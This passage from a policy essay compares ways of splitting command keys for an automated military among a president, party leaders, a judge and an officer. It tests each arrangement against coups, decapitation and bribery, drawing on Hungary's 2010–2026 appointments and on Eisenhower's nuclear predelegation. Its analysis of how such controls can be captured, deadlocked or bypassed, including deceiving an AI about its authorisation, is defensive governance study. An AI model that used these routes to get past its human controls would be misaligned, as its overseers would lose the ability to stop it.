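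The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes disputed this theory in their 2006 article *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*. Madison wrote before the country had national parties. A modern senator's re-election and chances of passing laws depend on his party, and when the president belongs to it, a defeat for the president hurts the senator too. Levinson and Pildes concluded that the branches check each other much as Madison hoped when opposing parties hold them, but that the checks may almost disappear when one party holds both. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) calls members of Congress "situational constitutionalists" if their concern for its powers depends on who is president.

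If they are right, the strength of the checks changes with each election. One party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress for 54 of the 68 years from 1901 to 1969, but for only about 18 of the 58 years from 1969 to January 2027. Divided government has become normal, but it usually begins partway through a presidency. Every president from Bill Clinton onward has begun his first term with his party controlling both chambers.

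The Senate's vote on 13 February 2021 was an unusually direct test of Madison's theory. The House had impeached Trump for inciting the attack on the Capitol, and the senators who judged him had fled that attack five weeks earlier. Fifty-seven senators voted to convict, ten short of the two-thirds needed. They included all fifty members of the Democratic caucus but only seven of the fifty Republicans. Some Republicans said that the Senate could not try a president who had left office, and their leader, Mitch McConnell, blamed Trump for the attack on the day he voted to acquit him. Even so, most of the senators who defended their branch were Democrats. The seven Republicans were still more than had ever before voted to convict a president of their own party.

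Parties have not always been so united. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for the power to add up to six justices to the Supreme Court. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, but it defeated the plan by 70 votes to 20. Many of those Democrats were southern conservatives who disagreed with Roosevelt about much else. Pildes (2010), in *Why the Center Does Not Hold*, says that American parties have since become more sharply separated than at any time after the late nineteenth century, so a modern president can expect fewer such defeats.

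Some officials nevertheless opposed their own side after the 2020 election. Trump asked Brad Raffensperger, the Republican who ran Georgia's elections, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Joe Biden's margin there. Raffensperger refused. Rusty Bowers, the Republican speaker of Arizona's House, would not let the legislature replace the state's electors. Judges, including several Trump appointees, rejected nearly all of the more than sixty lawsuits that he and his allies brought. In 1974, three of Richard Nixon's appointees joined a unanimous Supreme Court in ordering him to hand over his tapes.

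These people had to decide questions of fact or law, such as how many votes Biden had received or what a statute allowed, and their preferences did not change the answers. The senators of 2021 had much more freedom to decide what was best. Party loyalty will therefore probably affect a majority leader who decides whether an operation is a good idea more than a judge who rules only on whether it is legal.

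Officials who crossed the party also risked losing office. Bowers lost his primary in 2022, although Raffensperger won his. Of the ten House Republicans who had voted to impeach Trump, four retired, four lost primaries and two won re-election that year. Cassidy, one of the seven Republican senators who voted to convict, lost his primary in Louisiana in 2026. A majority leader deciding whether to approve the president's order would know that refusing could bring similar treatment.

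### What party loyalty does to the five holders

Suppose the president, the defence secretary and the majority leader always vote together and have a 20% chance of approving an improper order. The judge and the senior officer each decide independently, with the same 20% chance of approving it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the three allies need nobody else, so the order passes 20% of the time, as it would if the president had sole authority. Under a 4-of-5 rule, they also need the judge or the officer. At least one of those two approves 36% of the time, so the order passes 7.2% of the time (36% of 20%). If all five holders decided independently, the order would pass 5.8% of the time under the 3-of-5 rule and 0.67% of the time under the 4-of-5 rule.

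If an opposition leader who votes independently holds the majority leader's share instead, the president and the defence secretary still vote together but have only two approvals. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an order passes if they approve it with at least one of the other three, or if those three all approve it without them. An improper order then passes 10.4% of the time. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the pair needs at least two of the other three, and an improper order passes 2.1% of the time.

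The third row of the table covers the case where an opposition leader tries to embarrass the government by refusing proper orders. She approves only half of them, while everyone else approves 90%. The last row shows what happens if one party controls all five holders.

| Who votes together | Improper orders, 3-of-5 | Improper orders, 4-of-5 | Proper orders, 3-of-5 | Proper orders, 4-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
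| President, secretary and majority leader | 20% | 7.2% | 90% | 89% |
| President and secretary, with a fair-minded opposition leader | 10.4% | 2.1% | 97% | 87% |
| President and secretary, with an obstructive opposition leader | 10.4% | 2.1% | 94% | 81% |
| All five | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |

These probabilities are again only illustrative. Under a 4-of-5 rule, replacing the majority leader with an obstructive opposition leader stops about five more of every hundred improper orders, but also about eight more of every hundred proper ones. If there are nine proper orders for every improper one, the replacement is worthwhile when letting an improper order through does at least 14 times as much harm as blocking a proper one. That is easy to believe for orders to deploy troops at home, but much harder for orders to defend a border.

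Under a 3-of-5 rule, by contrast, even the obstructive opposition leader makes proper orders more likely to pass. Under the old arrangement, the three allies could block any order they disliked, but now the judge, the officer and the opposition leader can approve an order without the president.

The last row is the most worrying because raising the threshold no longer helps. Five people who always agree count as one holder, just as Tsebelis counts a disciplined party as one veto player. A party that stays in office long enough can choose even the judge and the officer, who belong to no party's leadership, so this case is less far-fetched than Americans may think.

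### How Fidesz filled the independent posts

Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution without anyone else's consent. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its small ally won 53% of the party-list vote and 68% of the seats.

Until then, a candidate for the Constitutional Court had needed a nomination from a committee with one seat for each party in parliament, and then a two-thirds vote. The new majority took control of the committee, enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen and lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers at the human rights group the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, concede in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* that the judges' elections complied with the law. But Fidesz had written that law alone and removed the rules that gave the opposition a real part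 in choosing judges.

The court resisted at first. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), by the legal scholar Tímea Drinóczi, recounts that in 2012 the court annulled parts of a set of rules that parliament had declared to be part of the constitution. In 2013 Fidesz wrote many of the same rules into the constitution itself. It also limited the court's review of amendments to whether parliament had followed the right procedure, and the court accepted the limit. A judge's veto is a weak check on a majority that can rewrite the law she applies.

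Other independent officials fared no better. András Baka, the head of the supreme court, criticised Orbán's judicial reforms and lost his post at the end of 2011, three and a half years before his term was due to end. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the government had removed him for his criticism.

Péter Polt, a former Fidesz politician, became chief prosecutor again in 2010. According to bne IntelliNews' *Viktor Orban's "bullet shield" and long-time chief prosecutor leaves post*, he alone decided which corruption cases went to court. His critics called him the party's "bullet shield" and accused him of keeping investigations of people close to Fidesz from ending in indictments.

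In June 2025, ten months before an election, Hungary's parliament moved Polt from prosecutor general, a post he would have held until 2028, to president of the Constitutional Court. It elected his successor, Gábor Bálint Nagy, to a nine-year term by 134 votes to 13, as Portfolio's *Hungarian MPs elect new Constitutional Court President, Prosecutor General* (2025) reports. The same majority had elected the country's president, Tamás Sulyok, whose term ran until 2029. Changing policy in about 35 areas, including parts of taxation and family policy, also required a two-thirds vote, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. A new government with an ordinary majority would have lacked control over much of the state.

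If Hungary had given one command key share each to the president, the defence minister, the majority leader, the head of the Constitutional Court and the senior military officer, one party would have chosen all five holders by 2025.

### What those holders did after the 2026 election

On 12 April 2026 a new party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz and won 141 of the 199 seats, enough to amend the constitution. That evening its leader, Péter Magyar, told eight officeholders to resign by 31 May, among them Sulyok, Polt, Nagy and the head of the supreme court. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The removal of high public office holders* (2026) records that none had left office by the deadline.

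On 29 May, Sulyok put questions to the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe. One of them, in the Sándor Palace's *Questions adressed to the Venice Commission* (2026), was whether a president elected by parliament should be politically accountable at all. That is a fair question about any officeholder whose job is to resist the majority. Magyar replied that Sulyok had never resisted the previous majority.

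On 13 July parliament passed an amendment that ended Sulyok's term. He could sign it or face impeachment, according to ICTJ's *Hungary's Parliament Votes to Remove Orban-Appointed President from Office* (2026). He signed, and left office six days after the vote. Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026) reports his view that the presidency no longer served as any kind of check. The amendment also introduced a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed Polt and three other judges from 1 September.

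Nagy at first refused to resign. After the election he reopened at least one closed case and said that a shake-up of the system often brings investigators new information, according to Daily News Hungary's *Prosecutor general refuses to resign* (2026). On 21 July his prosecutors raided the centre that ran Fidesz's computer servers while investigating embezzlement from a culture fund. He announced his resignation the next day, saying he wanted to protect the prosecution service from attacks aimed at him, according to ČT24's *Maďarský generální prokurátor podal demisi*. State television changed faster. Its evening news began to include a wider range of voices in the week after the election, according to a study cited in The Star's *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026).

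The Constitutional Court also had a chance to help Fidesz in August, when it heard challenges to the amendment. It rejected them all because the limit Fidesz had imposed in 2013 barred it from reviewing an amendment's content. Several judges in the majority disliked what Tisza had done but thought they had no power to stop it. Polt dissented, arguing that the court should first ask whether provisions like these were genuine constitutional rules, an approach much like the one it had used against Fidesz in 2012.

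The majority's decision does not prove that the judges were independent all along, because a judge who follows the law would probably have voted the same way as one who follows whoever has two-thirds of parliament. The judges had accepted the same limit when it helped Fidesz, and Verfassungsblog describes their reasoning as the convenient choice in August 2026. The new government could also change the court further if it wished.

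The evidence for lasting party loyalty is therefore mixed. Some officials seem to have been loyal to Fidesz, and others to whoever was in power. Both kinds are poor keyholders. Officials who are loyal to whoever is in power approve the current government's orders, and they don't obstruct the next government when it takes over. Party loyalists are most dangerous after their party loses, because they can then obstruct the new government.

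Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, Sulyok, Polt and a general Fidesz had chosen could have issued valid orders against the wishes of the newly elected government. Magyar could have replaced the general fairly soon. But under a 4-of-5 rule, Sulyok and Polt alone could have blocked every order until the constitutional amendment removing them took effect. If Tisza had won only 60% of the seats, it could not have passed that amendment.

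### One majority after another

In August parliament elected Baka, the judge Orbán had removed, as the new president. He received 140 votes, and Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026) notes that Tisza needed no opposition votes. Fidesz stayed away from the vote. The Hungarian president is also commander-in-chief, though the office is largely ceremonial.

Baka told parliament that a president must not see himself as an arm of the government, according to La Voz de Galicia's *El expresidente del Supremo húngaro András Baka jura el cargo* (2026). His career suggests he means it. But he owes the post to one party, and before his election he said Magyar's approach was justified if it opened the way to a new constitutional order.

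Fidesz, which itself removed Baka, says that Tisza used retroactive rules aimed at particular people. Others share part of this complaint. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticised the government for allowing only five days for public comment. Fazekas and colleagues accept that removing Sulyok could be justified but object that parliament gave almost no reasons for it. They would have ended the term of every constitutional judge chosen by Fidesz alone, because how a judge was chosen is a more objective test than whether he has turned 70.

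Tisza also gave some power away. The Constitutional Court can again choose its own president, and judges now propose the candidates for head of the supreme court. The Venice Commission is due to discuss the case on 11 and 12 December 2026 (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*), but its advice will not be binding.

Verfassungsblog's *Open Letter to the Hungarian Parliament* (2026), written by a group of public-law scholars, supported replacing the old officeholders but asked parliament to restrain itself in choosing their successors. Such restraint would be welcome, but a country should not rely on it to decide who can command an automated army.

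### Balancing the parties

The most direct remedy is to limit how many key holders may come from one party. Michigan's election board has two Democrats and two Republicans, and needs three votes to certify a result. In November 2020, one Republican member abstained even though Biden had won the state by about 154,000 votes. The other, Aaron Van Langevelde, said that the law gave him no choice and voted with the two Democrats. His party did not nominate him for another term. Neither party could certify a result alone, but the outcome still depended on Van Langevelde's honesty, because the board would have deadlocked if he had abstained too.

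The Federal Election Commission shows how a body divided between parties can deadlock when few members will break with their party. It has six seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and most important decisions need four votes. Its members have often split evenly along party lines. In May 2025, departures left it with three members, too few to act. A similar body in charge of an automated force would protect fairly well against a coup, but it couldn't order a response to an invasion while it was deadlocked or short of members.

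A president can also get around limits on party membership. If no more than two of the five keyholders may belong to his party, he can appoint a general who belongs to no party but shares his views. Requiring generals to declare a party would only make the officer corps more political.

Even a genuine balance between parties fails if they collude. From 1958 to 1974, Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives alternated the presidency and divided seats and government posts equally. Their pact helped to end a civil conflict that had killed perhaps 200,000 people, but it shut everyone else out of government. Gustavo Rojas Pinilla, a former dictator, narrowly lost the presidential election of April 1970. Many of his supporters believed that the two parties had cheated him, and some later helped to found a guerrilla movement named after the date of the vote. Under a party-balance rule, the two governing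 parties could have jointly approved sending automated forces against protesters who wanted to end their monopoly. Giving a share of command authority to a judge whom neither party had recently chosen would help a little, and giving one to a second opposition party would help more, though it would add another possible veto.

### Supermajorities, staggered terms and lots

The law could instead require parliament to approve each key holder by a majority large enough that government and opposition must agree. Hungary already required two-thirds, which failed because one party held two-thirds of the seats. A three-quarters requirement would have been safer, since Tisza's 141 seats are nine short of it and Fidesz also fell short in 2010. But either party could have used its two-thirds majority to remove that requirement, so changing the appointment procedure has to require as large a majority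 as making an appointment.

A stricter rule makes deadlock more likely. Spain's parliament needs a three-fifths vote to elect the council that oversees the country's judges. The council's term expired in December 2018, and the two main parties could not agree on new members until the summer of 2024. The old members, chosen when the conservatives had a majority, stayed in office in the meantime. The settlement gave each party ten of the twenty seats.

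Fazekas and colleagues want the opposition to have a real part in choosing Hungary's constitutional judges, with safeguards so that it cannot stall the process. As one safeguard, if the parties had not agreed within ninety days, each could submit three qualified names and the state could draw one of the six at random. A party would then gain less by holding out, though it might still gamble on the draw if it strongly preferred its own candidates.

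Staggered terms prevent a party from filling every post after one election victory. Suppose each of the five holders serves ten years and one term ends every two years. A party that wins power needs at least four years to choose three holders, and at least eight to choose all five. That would protect a country from a sudden landslide, but not from a party that stays in power as long as Fidesz, which governed for sixteen years. The delay could also leave a newly elected government facing three hostile holders for years after voters have rejected the party that chose them. Shorter terms would reduce that problem but let the next party gain control of the posts sooner.

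The protection also disappears if officeholders can choose when to leave. Polt's early move let Fidesz install a prosecutor until 2034 instead of leaving the choice to the parliament sitting in 2028. A successor to someone who leaves early should therefore serve only the rest of the original term. This rule would remove the extra years, though a party could still replace an ageing loyalist with a younger one.

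Choosing officeholders by lottery makes it even harder to install a compliant one. Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lot but elected its generals, presumably because it did not want to leave military skill to chance. Judges are better suited to a lottery, since any experienced judge should be able to decide whether an order is lawful. Suppose a third of the eligible judges would approve anything the president wanted. Requiring approval from two judges, drawn separately from a large pool, would reduce the chance of automatic approval from one in three to one in nine. Drawing them shortly before each decision would also leave less time to bribe or threaten them.

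Drawing judges by lot offers little protection if one party has chosen everyone in the pool. By 2025, Fidesz had chosen every judge on Hungary's Constitutional Court. A much larger pool of ordinary judges takes longer to fill with allies, which is a good reason to use one. The state would also have to hold the draw in public, or a president could rig it and claim the result was random.

A parliamentary majority does not appoint the leader of the opposition, so the opposition leader's share would have been the hardest for Fidesz or Tisza to capture by appointment. A majority can still affect who can hold the job. The July amendment barred anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again, which excludes Orbán, who first won a seat in 1990. Fazekas and colleagues call this the amendment's most problematic provision because it affects far more opposition members than Tisza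 members.

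## Five ways to divide the keys, tested on the same emergencies

Every kind of keyholder protects against some dangers and makes others worse. An opposition leader who would stop a coup might also delay the defence of a border, and a general who could respond to an invasion within minutes might lead a coup. One way to choose between arrangements is to test each against the same emergencies and work out who could act, who could block action and how long a response would take.

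### The rules and the test

The table sets out five allocations. The tiered rule has six holders because it adds an opposition leader to the five-holder example. Its numbers are only illustrative.

| Allocation | Who must approve an order | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| President alone | President | President |
| President and certifier | President and defence secretary | Either of them |
| 3-of-5 | Any three of the president, defence secretary, majority leader, judge and senior officer | Any three |
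| Compartmented | President, majority leader, opposition leader, and either the judge or the senior officer | The president or either party leader alone, or the judge and the officer together |
| Tiered: defence against attack | President alone for 48 hours, then any four of six holders | Nobody at first, but any two holders can stop it |
| Tiered: offensive or domestic use | Any five of six holders | Any two, who can also stop it later |

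American policy is closest to the first allocation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon ninety days to revise its autonomous-weapons directive so that AI operates within the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

The six emergencies are as follows:

- An enemy fires missiles and drones without warning, then sends troops over the border.
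- A president who has lost an election orders the force to occupy the capital.
- The senior officer and other generals try to overthrow the government.
- An attack kills the president and cuts off the defence secretary and the senior officer. The vice president takes over the president's share.
- One party holds the presidency and the legislature, and wants to use the force against protesters.
- A foreign state bribes one holder other than the president to refuse orders.

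The test assumes that a president can replace the defence secretary or the senior officer within a day, and that the successor's share works at once. In the coup, the senior officer uses her own share, and the plotters can force anyone they capture to approve an order.

The results below are inferences from the rules and these assumptions, not evidence. The times are guesses about how quickly people could answer.

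| Emergency | President alone | President and certifier | 3-of-5 | Compartmented | Tiered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack | President responds in minutes | Both respond in minutes | Any three respond, perhaps within half an hour | Four people must agree, which may take an hour or more | President defends in minutes; a counterattack abroad takes hours |
| President who lost an election | Acts in minutes; nobody can block | Acts within a day, after replacing a secretary who refuses | Acts within a day, after replacing the secretary and the officer if they refuse | Opposition leader blocks | Judge and opposition leader can block together, unless he calls it defence |
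| Officers' coup | One captive lets plotters use the force | Two captives to use it, one to paralyse it | Two captives to use it, two to paralyse it | Three captives to use it, one to paralyse it | Four captives for domestic use, but one for 48 hours of "defence" |
| Holders killed or cut off | Vice president acts in minutes | Nobody can act until a deputy secretary's share works | Vice president, majority leader and judge must all agree | Vice president, both party leaders and judge must all agree | Vice president defends in minutes; nobody can order an attack abroad |
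| One party in power | President acts in minutes | President acts in minutes | President, secretary and majority leader act in minutes | Opposition leader blocks | President also needs the judge or the opposition leader |
| One bribed holder | No other holder to bribe | Secretary blocks for up to a day | No effect | Either party leader blocks every order | No effect |

### Decisions in seconds and in minutes

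The argument that only one person can decide fast enough is weaker than the first row suggests, because some decisions must be made too quickly even for one person. In 2023 and 2024 the American destroyer *Carney* defended ships in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Its commander estimated that the crew had nine to twenty seconds in total to judge whether a missile was coming towards them and within reach, and to make sure nobody was on deck (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). According to the U.S. Navy, the crew shot down fifteen drones and four cruise missiles in one ten-hour engagement.

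No president could have approved each of those shots. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) expect the same problem with Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, which may have to assign interceptors to hundreds of launches within seconds. Every allocation of the keys therefore needs a standing order, which the holders approve in advance and the machines follow when certain conditions arise. The table assumes the holders have already approved one for shooting down incoming weapons.

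Some emergencies allow only minutes for a decision. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, calculates that a president facing a Russian missile attack would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options, less than the ten minutes in the *Defense Primer*. That is enough time for one president to decide, but probably not for four people in different places.

But a country can sometimes avoid deciding so quickly. According to a Carter administration critique published by the National Security Archive (2019), a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a proposal to let a president order a delayed response while under attack, so that he would be less likely to act on a false warning or fail to respond to a real one. The tiered rule is similar because it lets the force defend the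 country at once but makes any attack on enemy territory wait for other holders' approval.

Sole authority therefore helps most with decisions that the standing order does not cover and that cannot wait an hour, such as whether to give up a border town to save the troops around it. These decisions are important, but they are a small part of what an army decides.

Rushing several keyholders would also defeat much of the purpose of having them. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, told members of Congress in 2026 that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that an approval button alone "does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. If four officeholders approve a counterattack after two minutes with the same summary, their approvals probably don't amount to four separate checks.

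### Presidents, parties and generals

The 3-of-5 rule stops neither the defeated president, who can replace two of the other holders, nor the governing party, which already has three approvals.

The compartmented rule stops both because it requires the opposition leader's approval. But a majority that can rewrite the law could influence who holds that position by recognising a friendly small party as the official opposition, or by barring its strongest opponents from parliament, as Hungary's new majority did with long-serving members in 2026.

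The tiered rule does worse than the compartmented rule under one-party government. The president controls three of the six shares, and the majority leader gives him a fourth. If his party has also chosen the judge, as Fidesz had in Hungary by 2025, he has the five he needs, and the opposition leader can neither block the order nor stop it alone. Requiring the opposition leader's approval for every domestic operation would prevent this, but it would also have let Lyndon Johnson keep the paratroopers out of Little Rock.

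Giving the senior officer a share makes a coup easier if she is one of the plotters. Under the 3-of-5 rule she supplies one approval, so the plotters need only two captives, the same number as under the president-and-certifier rule. But those two can be any of the other four holders, so the plotters have six possible pairs to choose from instead of one. Under the compartmented rule, they must capture three particular people.

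But plotters who still have human soldiers may only want the machines to stay in their bases. Under the compartmented rule, capturing either party leader is enough to keep them there. Under the tiered rule, sending machines against rebel soldiers at home counts as domestic use, so all five of the other holders would have to approve. A president with sole authority could, if still free, order the machines within minutes to protect the government. This is probably the best argument for sole authority at home, but it applies only when the president is the victim rather than the plotter.

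### Dead, missing and bribed holders

The president-and-certifier rule requires only two approvals. But nobody can act under it when holders die, because both holders are particular executive officials, who often meet in the same building. In the test, the defence secretary is cut off but may be alive, so his deputy's share does not yet work. The 3-of-5 and compartmented rules have holders outside the executive, so the survivors can still act if they all agree.

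The US government takes this danger seriously. The first stage of its Golden Dome missile defense system, due by 2028, gives priority to defending against attacks by smaller hostile states and against "coercive decapitation", a surprise attack on a country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

Iran had prepared for the killing of its leaders by spreading authority instead. In 2008 its Revolutionary Guard, which controls most of the country's missiles, split into 31 provincial commands that could each fight without orders from the capital, according to Gulf News' *Iran's chain-of-command in chaos* (2026). On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the Guard kept fighting.

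Then somebody struck a port in Oman, which was mediating in the war. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that this "was not our choice" and that isolated units were acting on general advance instructions (NDTV's *"Oman Not Our Choice"*). He may have been making excuses to a neighbour, as the Associated Press suggested. But in July, when Iran had a new leader, Iranian forces reportedly carried out more strikes on Oman within a day of Araghchi's visit there. If his account is true, the standing instructions kept the force working but left nobody able to choose its targets. An automated force would follow such instructions even more strictly, so they would have to be narrow.

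The 3-of-5 rule does best against bribery because no single holder's approval is essential. The compartmented rule has the same weakness as the Polish Sejm, where a foreign government had to bribe only one member to block a decision. Giving each party two leaders with shares, either of whom could approve for the party, would force the foreign state to bribe both to block approval. It would also let a president go to whichever leader was more willing to approve.

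None of the five rules protects the country from a president who takes a bribe to do nothing. Under the 3-of-5 rule, he could replace the defence secretary and the officer with people who refused to act, leaving only two people who might approve. Under the tiered rule, the majority leader, opposition leader and judge would be one short of the four needed to order defence without him. The only remedy would be to remove him from office.

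### Who decides that an attack is under way

The tiered rule leads to no disastrous outcome in the table if everyone agrees on what counts as defence. But a president who wants to act alone has a reason to call his action defence, as he would under the nuclear bills that left that judgement to him.

The instructions President Eisenhower gave his commanders for using nuclear weapons without asking him are a useful model, because he worried about the same problem. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the triggers, which included a submarine launching missiles at the United States, a major assault on large American forces abroad, and a nuclear attack on the country itself. Eisenhower kept tightening the wording so that no commander would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

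Even so, the triggers were broad. Burr points out that the European commander could have answered a purely conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* also let a commander act when he judged there was no time for the president to decide, though it excluded minor attacks and limited the size of any response.

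One section of the instructions limited the commander's judgement by applying only if a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact occurred", as established by procedures that the president had approved (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*). The holders of command keys could likewise agree in peacetime on what evidence shows that an attack has begun, and program the machines to check for that evidence before accepting a defence order from the president alone.

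Such a test would have to work despite bad data and deliberate deception. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says that people can approve every decision in peacetime and that the system can become more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens when an enemy learns what triggers the change. They recommend writing the rules in advance, as Israel has done for air-raid warnings, which can go out without human involvement within seconds of a radar detection.

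A false siren only sends people to shelters, but a false interception can kill someone, and a false counterattack could start a war. In one mistaken interception, the crew of the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the Red Sea operations, according to The War Zone. Automatic evidence is therefore good enough for interception but not for an attack across the border. American presidents drew a similar line. They permitted the "almost automatic" use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere, according to the National Security Archive.

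Asking a second person to confirm the attack would help only if that person had separate information. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Petrov had only one alarm to doubt, while an officer working with modern AI might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

Making the test too strict is dangerous as well. In December 2023 drones flew over Langley, an American air base in Virginia, on seventeen consecutive nights. The base detected them, but nobody could establish their purpose and nobody had the authority to act. The following month a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It had arrived at the same time as a returning friendly drone, and nobody fired an interceptor.

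A safer approach is to define defence by what the machines may do and where, since a president can easily misstate his reasons. Under a defence order, they could shoot down incoming weapons anywhere and fight on the ground within fifty kilometres of the border, but ground units could never deploy near parliament, the courts or polling places. Even if a president called occupying the capital "defence", using the machines to do it would still require five approvals. The drawback is that an enemy who landed troops in the capital would at first meet only air defences, police and human soldiers.

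### Renewing a time limit

Eisenhower's instructions let a commander use his authority only until he could reach the president or whoever was acting in the president's place, but the instructions themselves had no end date. They stayed in force in "basically the same" form through the 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). John Kennedy left them in place when he took office. A standing order for machines should have an end date, perhaps a year away, so that new key holders have to read it and decide whether they agree.

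The president's defence order lapses after 48 hours unless it gets four approvals. He controls three, so he needs only one more, from the majority leader, the judge or the opposition leader. With the same probabilities as in the earlier examples, he would get an improper renewal 49% of the time. He would get four in a row only 6% of the time if the other three officeholders judged each renewal afresh, but people who have approved something once usually approve it again, and a loyal majority leader would approve every renewal.

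He might avoid needing a renewal by letting the order lapse after 48 hours and issuing a new one for the next attack, much as President Trump used a ceasefire to get around the sixty-day limit on the Iran war. The machines should therefore allow the president a total of 48 hours of sole authority in any thirty days, however many attacks occur.

An enemy could stage a small attack to use up the president's hours and then invade on the fourth day. Interception should not count towards the total, because it follows the standing order. Four holders could still authorise a longer defence, but they would need to be ready from the first night, so a president should start seeking their authorisation as soon as he gives his own order.

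Renewals could also become harder each time. South Africa's constitution lets parliament extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but each further extension needs 60%. This works well for emergencies at home, where a government might otherwise get used to its extra powers. It would be a mistake during an invasion, because a long war would give the enemy more time to bribe keyholders while the country needed more of them to agree. For defence against invasion, a law passed by the whole legislature for a named war and a fixed period would be better than repeated votes with rising thresholds.

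A broad trigger can make a time limit almost meaningless. In October 2026 Iran's new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, ordered his forces to respond immediately to any enemy threat, wherever it arose, according to *Моджтаба Хаменей*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. If an automated force had a similar order that expired when the threat ended, the order might never expire, because there is nearly always some threat.

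### Stopping the force without disarming the country

The tiered rule lets any two of the six holders stop an operation. This is consistent for offensive and domestic use, where two holders could also have blocked the operation at the start. But renewing a defensive operation is supposed to take only four approvals, and in practice it takes five, because two holders who disagree can stop the operation immediately. If they do this when the other four have approved a second week of fighting an invader, the country may lose the war.

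Requiring three holders to stop a defence operation would fix this and make bribery much less useful to an invader. If a foreign state had an independent 5% chance of corrupting each of the six holders, it would have a 26% chance of corrupting at least one, a 3.3% chance of corrupting at least two and a 0.2% chance of corrupting at least three. The 5% figure is invented, but the example shows why no single holder should be able to stop the country's defence.

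A higher stopping threshold also makes it harder to stop a president who has mislabelled a coup as defence. He controls three shares, so the majority leader, the judge and the opposition leader would all have to object. If the majority leader supported him, the other two could not stop him. This is another reason to keep ground units under a defence order away from the capital. Two holders could still stop a domestic operation.

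The president's control over other holders also matters when stopping an operation. Under a two-holder rule, a president bribed by an enemy could stop an operation with the help of a defence secretary he had just appointed. At least one of the holders who stop an operation should therefore be someone the president cannot dismiss. This requirement would also make it harder for a general in a coup to ground the machines protecting the government, because the defence secretary's help would not be enough.

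What the machines do after a stop order matters at least as much as who gives it. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, recommends that a machine pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. The mechanism that enforces this should be outside the AI, so that an enemy who deceives the AI cannot also convince it that it has permission. Defaulting to inaction is sensible for a strike abroad, but in air defence it would let an incoming missile through.

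A stop order should therefore return the force to its standing order instead of switching it off. Drones over foreign territory would come home and ground units would hold their positions, but the interceptors would keep firing. Two corrupt holders could then ruin an offensive, which is serious, but they could not shut down the defenses against an enemy's bombers. Changing the standing order should take five approvals.

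Two holders could still issue a new stop order every time the others restarted an operation. To prevent this, the machines could reject a second stop order from the same two people against the same operation unless a third holder joined them. The holders who wanted to continue might then change the operation slightly and call it new, so a restart should need as many approvals as the original order.

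The order also has to arrive in time. Under Eisenhower's instructions, the Atlantic commander had to warn his retaliatory crews that they might be recalled before they reached the target area (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*). For a drone that may lose its radio link, the original order could set a line where the drone turns back unless it receives a final confirmation. But an enemy who discovered the line would know where to jam the signal.
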